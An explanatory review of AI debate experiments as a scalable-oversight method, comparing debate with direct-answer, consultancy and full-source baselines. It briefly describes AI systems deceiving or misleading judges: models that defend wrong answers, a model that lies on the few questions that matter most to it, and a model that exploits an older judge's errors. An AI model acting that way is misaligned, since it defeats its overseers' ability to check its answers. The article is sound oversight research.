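# Does debate beat a judge answering alone? Baselines for AI debate and cases where debate lowers accuracy

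## What is AI debate, and what can a judge's accuracy be compared with?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more or can do more than their supervisors. Two models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the argument and picks an answer. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train models. Many later experiments involve no training. Researchers prompt existing models or hire people to argue, then count how often the judge picks the right answer.

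The judge's accuracy after hearing debates means little unless we compare it with her accuracy without them. A score of 75% is an improvement if she would have scored 50% without debates, but a decline if she would have scored 85%.

Debate is studied with a judge weaker than the debaters because developers may have to train models whose outputs their supervisors cannot reliably check. Developers train chatbots partly by having people score their outputs and making high-scoring outputs more likely, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training teaches a model to sound truthful rather than to be truthful. The problem remains if a model replaces the people. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton,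 Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as natural for a developer to have the previous generation of a model judge the next one during training, but the new model can then learn to exploit the old one's systematic mistakes. Tasks such as open-ended research or summarising very long documents have no answer key that would reveal this. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight.

In the original game, two models see a question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one side's win is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The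 judge follows this single line of objection and reply until it reaches a claim that he or she can assess, without anyone listing every consideration about every destination.

Irving and colleagues hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute, since an opponent who wants to win will look for the flaw. If so, the winning strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, and the judge gets reliable answers to questions the judge could not have settled alone. They treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question, although theorists have since proved guarantees for idealised forms of the game, for example in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026).

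### How an experiment runs

The version that researchers usually test is narrower than the original. In the main design of *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), each question has two answer options, one right and one wrong, and the experimenters assign one to each debater. The debate lasts three rounds. In each round, both debaters write up to 150 words at the same time, having seen only what the other wrote in earlier rounds. The judge reads the full transcript before giving a verdict. The details vary between experiments. In the one by Michael and colleagues, human judges could question the debaters and decide when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered the judges' score.

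In "assigned debate", one of the two debaters has to defend a wrong answer, whereas in the original game both could state the same answer. Answers are assigned partly because two copies of one model will often prefer the same option, which leaves nobody to argue for the other. Assignment also creates the case that matters for safety, in which a capable model argues for a falsehood and the judge has to notice. Khan and colleagues advise giving both debaters the same instructions and never telling one of them that its answer is wrong, because a model that knows this may concede. The judge would then score 100%, and the result would be useless for questions where neither the experimenter nor the model knows the answer.

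Other designs are less strict about assigning sides. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) introduced open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it would choose itself and the other argues for the remaining answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) drops assigned sides altogether. In its proposer-critic debate, one model writes and defends a solution, and a second model decides for itself whether to agree or object, so both can be right or both wrong. The judge then rules on whether the solution is correct.

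"Debate" is also the name of a different technique. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), several copies of a model answered a question separately, read one another's answers and revised their own over a few rounds, until they mostly converged. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes the typical version, in which a majority vote then decides the final answer. There is no separate judge, and no model has to defend a position it no longer believes. These experiments can help show whether a group of models reasons better than one model, but not whether a weak judge can supervise a strong model.

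### What the judge can see

Much of the evidence on judged debate comes from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles averaging roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The question writers read each text in full first. About half of the questions form a HARD subset. Most annotators who had only 45 seconds per question to skim or search the text got these wrong, while annotators with unlimited time established the right answer. Debate researchers favour the HARD questions about old science-fiction stories, because a judge is unlikely to have read the story and cannot work out its plot from general knowledge. Each question has four options. For a debate, Khan and colleagues kept the right one and the "best distractor", the wrong option that annotators had found most tempting.

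Only the debaters can read the story, which makes this a hidden-source task and means that a debater could invent passages. Irving and colleagues had already remarked that two sides cannot usefully debate a coin flip if nobody ever reveals the coin. To catch invented passages, the system that Khan and colleagues built uses software to compare each quotation with the story, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and label it verified if the words match exactly. They instruct the judge to trust only quotations with that label. A verified quote can still mislead, because the label confirms only that the words are in the story, and the next sentence may change their meaning.

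In a fully visible task, such as a mathematics problem or a piece of code with its specification, the judge sees everything the debaters see, so any gap between them is one of ability. Other designs give the judge limited access. In early experiments by Parrish and colleagues, which *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) contrasts with its own, the judge could look at the story for a short time.

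Researchers disagree about which setting better models the supervision of very capable AI. Khan and colleagues recommend hiding the source from the judge. This forces the judge to rely on the debaters, whereas a judge who can see everything may ignore the transcript and answer from its own knowledge. It also lets experimenters use the best available model as the judge. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, object that missing information is a poor proxy for missing ability, because even a knowledgeable judge can fall for a sophisticated lie. Gaps in information and in ability both seem real. Irving and colleagues imagined questions about the whole internet, which no human judge could read, so a source that only the debaters have read isn't inherently artificial. But a judge who improves on a hidden-source task may have done so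 simply because the debaters revealed parts of the story, so the improvement is weak evidence that it can spot a bad argument.

### One judge under each condition

In this invented example, a judge named Nora has to answer a question about a story. The question is why a doctor on a remote space station sends a rescue ship away. Option A is that the doctor thinks the ship's crew are carrying an infection. Option B is that she wants to keep a discovery to herself. A is right, though early in the story the doctor tells a friend that the discovery will make her rich.

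The lowest baseline is chance, which can be calculated without an experiment. If Nora picks between two answers by tossing a coin, she is right 50% of the time, so a method that is no more accurate than that hasn't helped her.

For a **direct answer**, Nora sees only the question and the two options. She might lean towards A because frightened doctors are common in such stories. Khan and colleagues call this the "naive" judge, and Kenton and colleagues, in their 2024 experiments, call it "QA without article". It measures how well the judge does with background knowledge, lucky guesses and, for a model, anything it memorised about the dataset in training. Comparing debate with the direct answer shows whether hearing the debaters helped the judge at all.

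Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, measure the same thing without a separate condition by asking a judge for an answer before the debate and again afterwards. In this design, Nora would choose A or B first, and the experimenters could see whether the debate changed her answer, and in which direction.

In a **full-source answer**, also called "expert" or "QA with article", Nora reads the whole story and answers alone. This measures how well the judge does with complete information and no advocates, so it serves as a rough ceiling on hidden-source tasks. If her accuracy after a debate comes close to it, a few hundred words of argument were nearly as useful to her as the whole story. On a fully visible task, the judge already has all the information, so this condition is the same as the direct answer.

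In **consultancy**, Nora hears from one adviser, who has read the story and argues for one option. Michael and colleagues introduced this setup, in which a coin toss decides which option the adviser gets. If it gets B, it quotes the line about becoming rich and changes the subject when Nora asks whether anyone in the story seems ill. She does not know which option it was assigned, and if she always believes it, she will be right half the time. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of RLHF, where one unreliable expert faces a person who cannot check it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in the same position. Experimenters usually give the lone adviser twice the space of a single debater, so that the judge reads about the same amount either way. Comparing debate with consultancy therefore isolates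 the effect of an opponent.

In **open consultancy**, the adviser chooses which answer to defend. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, defined it as a training scheme in which the expert chooses an answer, justifies it, and is rewarded according to how convincing the judge finds the justification. In experiments without training, the adviser argues for the answer it would give if asked directly. A competent adviser will usually argue for A, but if it has misread the story, it will sincerely argue for B. If Nora always defers, she now scores whatever the adviser scores, so an adviser who is right nine times in ten gives her 90% accuracy without any scrutiny. Debate therefore has to beat a judge who is advised by a mostly reliable expert. Elasky and colleagues also tried double consultancy, with two independent advisers, to check whether debate's advantage comes merely from having a second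 model work on the problem.

Proposer-critic debate needs adjusted baselines because the judge has a different task. Nora now reads one proposed answer and marks it right or wrong, instead of choosing between A and B. The closest equivalent to judging alone is marking the answer without seeing any arguments. The chance baseline also changes, because a judge who approves everything scores 70% if 70% of the proposals are correct. Elasky and colleagues therefore report a measure that gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect proposals.

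### Which baseline goes with which gap

In an appendix advising other researchers, Khan and colleagues sort debate experiments into three regimes by how the debaters differ from the judge, and name a baseline for each.

| What separates them | Example | Baseline that Khan and colleagues name |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters know more | All are GPT-4-Turbo, but the judge lacks the text | Consultancy with one copy of the model |
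| Debaters are more able | GPT-4-Turbo debaters, GPT-3.5-Turbo judge | The judge model answering alone |
| Neither | All are GPT-4-Turbo with the same information | The same model answering alone |

One proposal is to let the model see a few worked examples or reason step by step before it answers alone. A direct answer is easier for debate to beat than one the judge has had time to reason through. In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues asked the judge for direct answers without worked examples.

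This pairing is reasonable up to a point. Without the story, Nora is close to guessing, so her direct answer is easy to beat, and a single adviser who has read the story is a harder baseline. Once she can see the whole problem, her own answer becomes the harder baseline. Debate is useless if she does equally well by ignoring the debaters, and harmful if she does better alone. The setting with no gap at all is mainly of interest for self-improvement, where the question is whether a model gets more accurate by arguing with itself.

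Consultancy is still a lenient test if the adviser is wrong half the time, as Kenton and colleagues (2024) suspected. They would see strong evidence for debate if the judge did significantly better with debate than when answering directly and, on tasks where the source is hidden from the judge, even did at least as well as when reading the source.

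## How good does debate look when the judge cannot read the source, and when the judge can?

The earliest experiments with QuALITY stories found that debate did not help. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 freelance writers to read the stories in full and argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short excerpts from the text. Writers earned a bonus of $0.10 when a judge chose a right answer they had defended, and $0.50 when a judge chose a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

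The 194 judges were online workers with 90 seconds per question. They could use that time to search the story, so the source was only partly hidden from them. They alternated between seeing the story alone, the story with the excerpts, and the story with both excerpts and arguments. On the questions with the best-established distractors, about half of them, the workers scored 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the excerpts added, and 71.7% with both excerpts and arguments. The ranking was the same on the other questions, so the excerpts helped but adding arguments to them did not. In a follow-up survey, 21 of 91 workers said they ignored the arguments, some from the start and some after finding them too misleading.

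The opposing writers in that experiment had not responded to each other, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in bad arguments. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of counter-arguments. They kept the best 16 judges from a pilot group of 32 and allowed them five minutes per judgment. Every judge now saw the excerpts. Judges answered correctly 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% with both arguments and counter-arguments, a drop too small to be statistically significant. Judges could also abstain. When the researchers changed the payments so that it made sense to abstain below 75% certainty, the slight disadvantage disappeared. Judges then gave 4.9 right answers for every wrong one after the counter-arguments, the same ratio as without any arguments.

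Both experiments compared debate with a strong baseline. Judges who saw no arguments still had some time with the story, and in the two-turn experiment they also saw the passages that the writers on both sides thought most relevant. They therefore had much of the information that a debate could have given them. The experiments tested whether arguments about the evidence help judges who already have that evidence, and the arguments did not help these judges.

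### Hiding the story completely

Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the story at all. Judges saw only what the debaters wrote and the passages they quoted, which were limited to 250 characters per turn. Nineteen people, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Before each debate, the judge estimated how likely each answer was, and in 91% of debates the estimate was between 45% and 55%. A judge answering without a debate would have been right about half the time, so 50% can serve as the baseline.

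| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| AI debate (GPT-4) | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy (GPT-4) | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

Judges did ten points better with two human debaters than with one human consultant. If the opponent made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance in about one in 25 such experiments (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, there was no significant difference between debate and consultancy.

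The comparison with the direct answer is harsher in the last column, which gives the judges' scores. A judge's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability she finally gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time she asked for another round. A judge who says 50–50 and stops at once scores −1, and only judges of human debates did better than that. Judges in the other conditions scored below −1 even though they were right at least 74% of the time, because the rule heavily penalizes confident mistakes and deducts points for extra rounds. Human debates ended after 2.7 rounds on average, and human consultancies after 4.

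GPT-4 was a poor debater partly because it quoted so little. In debates, it supplied 127 characters of new quotation per round, while people supplied 362, out of a possible 500 for the two sides together. About a third of what it quoted in debates was repetition. It was also less convincing when it acted as a consultant and defended the wrong answer. It persuaded the judge 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants. Since the judge usually rejected GPT-4's wrong answers without hearing from an opponent, adding one could help less.

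The experimental setup changed while the researchers were collecting data. They started running debates in February 2023, developed the consultancy baseline in June and added GPT-4 in July, and the mix of participants also changed. They report partial controls for this, but the p-value is 0.04, so even small differences could make the result statistically insignificant. In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael still took the result as a reason to use debate for hard tasks once models are strong enough, but cautioned that it came from a single domain.

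### Debate between stronger models

In February 2024, Khan and colleagues reported a benefit from debate with AI debaters, which experiments the year before had not found. They used GPT-4-Turbo, a newer model than the one in the New York experiments, and gave it more help. For each turn, a debater drafted 16 arguments, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. The consultants had the same help. The 21 human judges were chosen from 30 recruits based on how much they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. The researchers did not select them by accuracy because that would have required knowing the right answers.

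| Condition | Model judge | Human judges | Questions behind the human figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 48% | 60% | A separate batch of 24 |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% | 47 test questions |
| Debate | 76% | 88% | The same 47 |
| Full-source answer | 92.5% | 89% | The HARD subset, answered by QuALITY's own annotators |

Debate beat the direct answer by 28 points for both model and human judges. It also beat consultancy, by 22 points for the model and 10 for people. The human result held whether the judges only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) or could question the debaters (p = 0.048), and asking questions did not make them more accurate. When the researchers discarded debate verdicts that human judges gave with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and the remaining verdicts were 94% accurate. Pooling up to six people's verdicts on the same question, weighted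 by confidence, raised accuracy with debate to between 95% and 98%.

The four figures in the human column come from three groups of questions, so comparing them takes some care. People remember stories, so the researchers could not ask a judge to answer a question directly and then judge a debate about the same question. They measured the 60% on 24 other questions, in an experiment with 480 judgments. Some of the 28-point gain could therefore come from one batch being easier than the other, but probably not much, since human judges of debates scored between 86% and 92% in earlier trials on other batches.

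The 89% is a weaker comparison because it is the accuracy of annotators with unlimited time to read the text, measured across the whole HARD subset with four options per question. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every such annotator had answered correctly, and removed two of the options. They expect that people who read the story would score above 89% on these two-option questions. So 88% after a debate does not show that hearing a debate is as good as reading the story.

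For the model judge, Khan and colleagues ran the comparison on the 47 test questions and again on a set of 400. They report 75.6% for debate and 92.5% for the full-source answer, but do not say beside those figures which set they come from. This matters because a score around 76% on only 47 questions has a standard error of about six percentage points. On the 400 questions, debate again did significantly better than both consultancy and the direct answer. The direct answer scored 48%, no better than chance, which suggests that the judge had not memorised the answers, even though the stories are in the public domain and models have probably trained on them.

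These results come from models of 2023 and early 2024. Later models have long overtaken them, so 76% is not an estimate of what a current judge would score.

### Performance gap recovered

A gain of 28 points means one thing if the judge could have gained 30 and another if the judge could have gained 50. To allow for this, Khan and colleagues also report performance gap recovered (PGR), a measure from earlier work on using weak models to supervise strong ones. It is the share of the distance between the direct answer and the full-source answer that a method covers:

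PGR = (protocol − direct answer) / (full-source answer − direct answer)

The "protocol" is the judge's accuracy under the method being tested. For the model judge, the gap is 92.5 − 48 = 44.5 percentage points. Debate covers 75.6 − 48 = 27.6 of them, or 62%, and consultancy covers 54 − 48 = 6, or about 13%. Khan and colleagues report 60% for debate on the set of 400 questions, so the choice of question set makes little difference here. They also found that with a more capable judge, the share of the gap covered rose for debate and fell for consultancy.

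In the human results, the share of the gap that debate and consultancy close depends on how accurate we assume a judge with the full source would be. If that accuracy is 89%, debate recovers 28 of the 29 points above the 60% baseline, or 97%, and consultancy recovers 18, or 62%. If a careful reader would get every filtered question right, the gap is 40 points, and debate recovers 70% of it and consultancy 45%. The true shares are probably somewhere in between, but all these percentages are approximate because the 60% comes from a different batch.

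The same calculation can be done for the human debaters in New York. Michael and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 92.5% by asking debaters, who had read the story, whether the official answer was correct. If a direct answer is 50% accurate, human debate recovers 80% of the gap between that and the ceiling, and human consultancy recovers 56%. Khan and colleagues coincidentally also report 92.5%, but their figure is the measured accuracy of a model reading the text.

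On a fully visible task the formula is undefined, because the direct answer and the full-source answer are the same and the denominator is zero. Suppose a judge solves 80% of the problems alone and 75% after hearing debates. Debate has lowered the judge's accuracy by five points, but the formula gives −5 divided by 0. It would also be undefined if debate had raised accuracy by five points.

The PGR becomes unstable even before the gap closes completely. If reading the source raises a judge's accuracy only from 85% to 90%, a one-point change in accuracy after the debate moves the PGR by 20 percentage points. For fully visible tasks, researchers could replace the full-source accuracy with the accuracy of the debaters answering on their own, which would give a usable number whenever the debaters are stronger than the judge. But that number would measure how much of the debaters' ability reaches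 the judge, so it couldn't be compared with the 62% above, which mostly measures how much of the story reaches the judge.

A high PGR is also possible without much debate. If the debaters copied out the whole story, the judge would recover the entire gap by reading it. Michael and colleagues penalized judges for extra rounds partly to rule this out. Their human debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, so the debaters had to choose that text well.

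### Three hidden sources instead of one

All of these results came from QuALITY. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues added two more hidden-source tasks. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles. GPQA-extractive uses very difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and the hidden text is an expert's explanation of the correct answer. They sampled 128 questions per task. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, and the judge was Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro or Gemini 1.5 Pro.

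On the three tasks combined, debate beat the direct answer for every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, which did no better with a debate than without one. Debate also beat consultancy. But all four judges were most accurate when they read the text themselves. Kenton and colleagues conclude that even a weak model does best when it uses the information directly. They had said that one sign of strong evidence for debate would be a judge matching the accuracy it reaches with the full source, and no judge did.

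For a text of a few thousand words, giving it to the judge works better than staging a debate about it. This is only a weak objection to debate as a method of supervision, because debate is meant for cases where the judge cannot read or follow the source. It does mean that debaters fail to convey some of what the judge would learn from reading the text. Khan and colleagues measured this loss at about 17 percentage points of accuracy for the model judge.

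The two added tasks are also less clean tests than QuALITY. A judge model may already know the answer to a BoolQ question from its training, so hiding the article would make little difference. In GPQA-extractive, the debater with the wrong answer must find support in a text written to explain why another answer is right. This should make the honest debater's job unusually easy, since real sources are seldom so one-sided.

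### Evidence or reasoning?

Much of the improvement may come from the quotations. Parrish and colleagues had found that excerpts helped their judges while arguments did not, and when Khan and colleagues showed a model judge the quotations without the arguments, its accuracy went up.

In the first round, both debaters write at the same time, so neither can answer the other. If judges learn from seeing claims attacked, their accuracy should rise in later rounds. Among the model judges that Khan and colleagues tested, accuracy was highest after one or two rounds, and further rounds did not improve it. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. They suspect that judges can settle QuALITY questions from the opening statements. If so, the task hardly tests whether debaters can expose flaws in an opponent's answer, which is a large part of the reason to use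 debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* also found that replies did not help, as judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two.

In the New York experiments, however, human consultants revealed more of the story than pairs of human debaters did (5.8% against 3.5%), but their judges were less accurate, so the amount of evidence can't explain debate's advantage. In a debate, the opponent supplies the damaging passage that a consultant arguing for the wrong answer leaves out. Michael and colleagues also suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent could have refuted it but didn't, which would let the judge trust some statements without seeing a quotation. Replies may also matter more to people than to models. In a quarter of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after one round,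 before either side could respond to the other.

These experiments establish at most that two opposed advisers are good at getting relevant evidence to a judge who lacks it. That is useful, and not only for easy questions. In the experiments with trained debaters, debate led single consultancy by nine percentage points on both easy questions (82.5% to 73.5%) and hard ones (65.7% to 56.7%). But none of this shows that debate helps a judge reason better about evidence the judge can already see.

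### The argument over the abstract

Khan and colleagues did not mention this limit or the dataset in the first version of their abstract. They wrote that debate "consistently helps both non-expert models and humans answer questions". When the team announced the paper online, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that he liked it but thought the abstract overstated the result. He wrote that hidden-passage debate on QuALITY is a narrow domain and effectively assumes that the debaters and the judge are equally intelligent and differ only in what they know. As he understood it, debate had also failed on other tasks. He therefore thought readers should take the paper as having found a case where debate works well, which is a weaker claim than having chosen an interesting task and then found that debate works on it. He suggested physics questions as a more natural test, with a notably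 weaker model as the judge and that model's own attempt at the problem as the baseline.

Greenblatt did not think the researchers had hidden anything. Their discussion of limitations covered the first point, and he considered their choices reasonable for the time. He guessed that debate without a hidden source failed because the available models offered no good pairing of judge and debaters. GPT-3.5 was too weak to judge an argument, while Claude and GPT-4 were too close to the debaters in ability to show a benefit.

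Dan Valentine, a co-author of the paper, accepted the criticism and promised to qualify the abstract. He agreed that debate needed testing in other domains, and confirmed that the team had first tried it without success on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. He thought the transcript mostly added noise when the judge was already accurate alone, and that the debaters didn't know enough to argue well when it wasn't. He gave these failures little weight because the team had spent only a few weeks on them and had trained no models. He also noted that even on QuALITY, the large gains came with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. In the paper's main comparison, debate helped the Claude 2.1 judge only slightly and showed no clear benefit for GPT-3.5.

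In July 2024, Khan and colleagues posted a version that begins the disputed sentence with "On the QuALITY comprehension task" and adds that the weaker models, which lack the story, are otherwise as capable as the debaters. Greenblatt's criticism seems right, and these additions address most of it, but the abstract still omits the failures on other tasks and the title still makes the general claim.

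Before GPT-5 existed, Valentine also said he wanted to see it debate before a GPT-4 judge with the same information, on tasks where GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4 when each answered alone. He would think less of debate if the debates didn't help GPT-4 do better than it did when answering directly.

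## Is a single adviser who is wrong half the time a fair comparison?

Some of debate's largest leads on QuALITY stories, such as the 22 points Khan and colleagues found with a model judge, are over a consultant who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* rightly mentions this condition whenever it summarises such results. The condition largely determines how well consultancy can do.

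### What the even split does to the score

Under assigned consultancy, a judge's accuracy is the average of how often she accepts the adviser's answer when it is right and how often she rejects it when it is wrong.

accuracy = ½ × (right answers accepted) + ½ × (wrong answers rejected)

Suppose the adviser would get 84% of the questions right if it could choose its own answers, but it has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always trusts it would score 50%. She would score the same with an adviser who knew everything, because that adviser would also have to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

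Under open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it believes, which is correct 84% of the time, so a judge who always trusts it also scores 84%. Judges scored the same after debates between people in New York, compared with 74% under assigned consultancy. A judge could have matched the debates by deferring to such an adviser without reading its arguments.

Most judges do some checking. Judges in New York rejected 60% of the human consultants' wrong answers. If consultants were assigned right and wrong answers equally often, an overall accuracy of 74% means that the judges accepted about 88% of right answers. With the same two rates and an adviser who is right 84% of the time, accuracy in open consultancy would be 0.84 × 88% + 0.16 × 60%, or 83.5%. The judge's accuracy rises by more than nine points, though she is no better at recognising wrong answers. She would do about as well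 by always trusting the adviser, because she rejects about as many right answers as wrong ones. In practice, she would probably trust the adviser more if she knew that it was usually right.

The even split especially lowers the accuracy of judges who tend to agree with whatever they hear. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Samuel Arnesen and colleagues report that an untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge sided with the consultant 72% of the time. Since the consultant was right in only half of the sessions, the judge must have accepted a wrong answer in at least 22% of them, so its accuracy was at most 78%. They also note that the GPT-4-Turbo judge in the experiments by Khan and colleagues agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. By the same reasoning, its accuracy with those consultants was below 60%. Part of debate's 22-point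 lead in those experiments therefore comes from the judge's tendency to agree with the consultant.

An adviser who is wrong half the time can be worse than none. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's accuracy in assessing claims about COVID-19 fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after assigned consultancy, while those who heard debates improved.

### Why experimenters toss a coin

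Michael and colleagues wanted to simulate the worst case of RLHF, in which a model's choice of answer is no evidence that the answer is true. Choosing the adviser's answer by coin toss reproduces this, because the judge can learn only from the argument.

A researcher who had used this design gave more practical reasons in a reply to *Open consultancy*, the post in which Fabien Roger proposed letting the adviser choose which answer to defend. A judge in open consultancy can score well by deferring to the model without supervising it at all, whereas a judge of an assigned debate doesn't know which answer the model prefers. Comparing the two scores would then mostly measure how much each judge knew at the start, but the experimenters wanted to know how much judges learned from each method. Differences between methods are also harder to detect when deference alone gives a high score. The researcher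 added that nobody should use consultancy with a coin toss to answer real questions, and that open consultancy should be compared with an open form of debate.

Roger accepted an adviser whose side is chosen by coin toss as a "debugging baseline" for people trying to make debate work. But he had read many of the papers as being about how to get good answers from an untrusted expert. For that purpose, debate should have to beat the best alternative, and an adviser who must argue for a falsehood half the time is easy to beat.

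Roger's argument for letting an untrusted model pick its side depends on training the model to convince the judge. If the right answer is easier to argue for than the wrong one, the model has to argue for the right one to get the reward, whatever its motives. After training, the user takes the model's answer as final. The scheme fails on questions where the wrong answer is at least as easy to defend and the model is trying to mislead. A coin toss would be more accurate on those questions, but Roger notes that anyone who knew this about a question could toss the coin without consulting a model.

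He also describes cases in which open consultancy beats debate. Suppose arguments for the truth are slightly more convincing on average, but each argument's effect on the judge varies a lot and the expert cannot predict it. In a debate, the judge picks whichever argument convinces her more, so she is right only slightly more than half the time. In open consultancy, the adviser has to choose a side in advance and does best by choosing the truth every time, so the judge is always right in this example.

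Another commenter objected to the example's assumption that an argument is equally convincing whether or not anyone opposes it. An expert can write a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a layperson who sees only one of them might accept either. In a debate, the layperson would see both and have to choose. If the truth becomes more convincing through this comparison, a lone adviser has much less reason to tell it. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better for very capable models, but said that only experiments could show when and for which tasks this starts to matter. He gave a 70% probability that open consultancy, with proper training, would beat both debate and ordinary consultancy on QuALITY.

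### What happened when the adviser could choose

Kenton and colleagues tested both open forms in 2024, but without training. They had already run consultancies in which Gemini 1.5 Pro defended each of the two answers, so for open consultancy they kept only the sessions where the assigned answer was the one the consultant's model gave when asked directly. For open debate, they reused the existing debates and labelled the debater whose assigned answer matched the model's own choice as the protagonist. The debates and verdicts stayed the same, so accuracy in open debate is almost identical to accuracy in assigned debate. The label only lets us see how judges did when the stronger model was right and when it was wrong.

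In open consultancy, judges were very accurate when the adviser had chosen the right answer and did badly when it had chosen the wrong one. In open debate, the gap in accuracy between these two cases was smaller. Judges caught many more of the stronger model's mistakes, but they also rejected more of its correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider catching more mistakes the more important effect, because a supervisor is there to notice when the stronger model is wrong.

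Commenting on the team's forum post, Roger noticed that in the first overall results, judges were about as accurate with open consultancy as they were alone on tasks where nothing was hidden from them. This was puzzling, because a weak judge who trusted Gemini 1.5 Pro would have done better. He guessed that judges had been too suspicious because nobody had told them that the adviser was arguing for its real opinion.

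His comment prompted the team to check its code, and they found a bug. The filter had selected sessions using the weak judge's direct answers instead of the consultant's. In effect, the consultant was arguing for whatever the judge already believed, which explains why the judge was about as accurate as it was alone. Correcting the filter left debate's accuracy unchanged but raised open consultancy's to roughly that of the strong model answering directly, which put it above open debate.

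The team revised the plots in its post on 11 July 2024 and said the main change was higher accuracy for open consultancy. The second version of the paper, from the same month, includes the correction and a new plot comparing open and assigned consultancy. However, its text still describes open consultancy and open debate as roughly equal on tasks with no hidden information, which is hard to reconcile with the team's account of the correction. The abstract, which is the same in the NeurIPS version, mentions only the comparison that favors debate, in which judges are less often convinced by the wrong answer.

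Both findings can be true at once. In this invented example, a judge in open consultancy answers correctly 95% of the time when the stronger model advising her is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. In open debate, the rates are 85% and 50%. The table shows how her overall accuracy changes with the stronger model's reliability.

| How often the stronger model is right | Judge always trusts it | Open consultancy | Open debate |
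|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| 75% | 75% | 76.3% | 76.3% |
| 84% | 84% | 83.0% | 79.4% |
| 95% | 95% | 91.3% | 83.3% |

The judge behaves the same way in every row, but debate wins by ten points when the stronger model is right half the time and loses by eight when it is right 95% of the time. An experiment with a 50/50 adviser measures only the first row, while an experiment with a good model that answers honestly usually matches a lower row. The advisers that Kenton and colleagues used had no incentive to deceive, so deferring to them was a good strategy.

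Deference would be disastrous with a model that is usually honest but lies about the few questions that matter most to it, and such a model's average accuracy could still be 95%. Roger regards open consultancy as a way to find out what a model believes, and was not surprised that it failed to catch the model's mistakes. He most wanted to see an experiment that trains an adviser to be as convincing as possible and lets it choose its side, to test whether it eventually argues for answers it thinks are wrong because it can more easily convince the judge of them. The filtered transcripts can't answer this, because nobody had trained the adviser to convince the judge.

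### Two advisers who never hear each other

In assigned consultancy, unlike in debate, the judge hears only one side and nobody responds to it. To separate the effects of these two differences, Arnesen and colleagues added two intermediate conditions. They trained a GPT-4-Turbo judge on human verdicts so that it would stop agreeing with consultants too readily, and tested it on 433 hard QuALITY questions. The arguments came from Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model trained to argue.

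| Condition | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | The case for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | The case for each answer, in separate sessions | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, but neither adviser has seen the other's | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases, with replies | 77% |

In ensembled consultancy, the experimenters average the judge's probabilities from the two sessions. Suppose the judge gives answer A a probability of 80% after hearing the case for A, and gives answer B 70% after hearing the case for B. The judge has agreed with both advisers, but its second verdict leaves 30% for A, so A averages 55% and wins. Averaging cancels the judge's general tendency to agree and leaves the difference in strength between the two cases.

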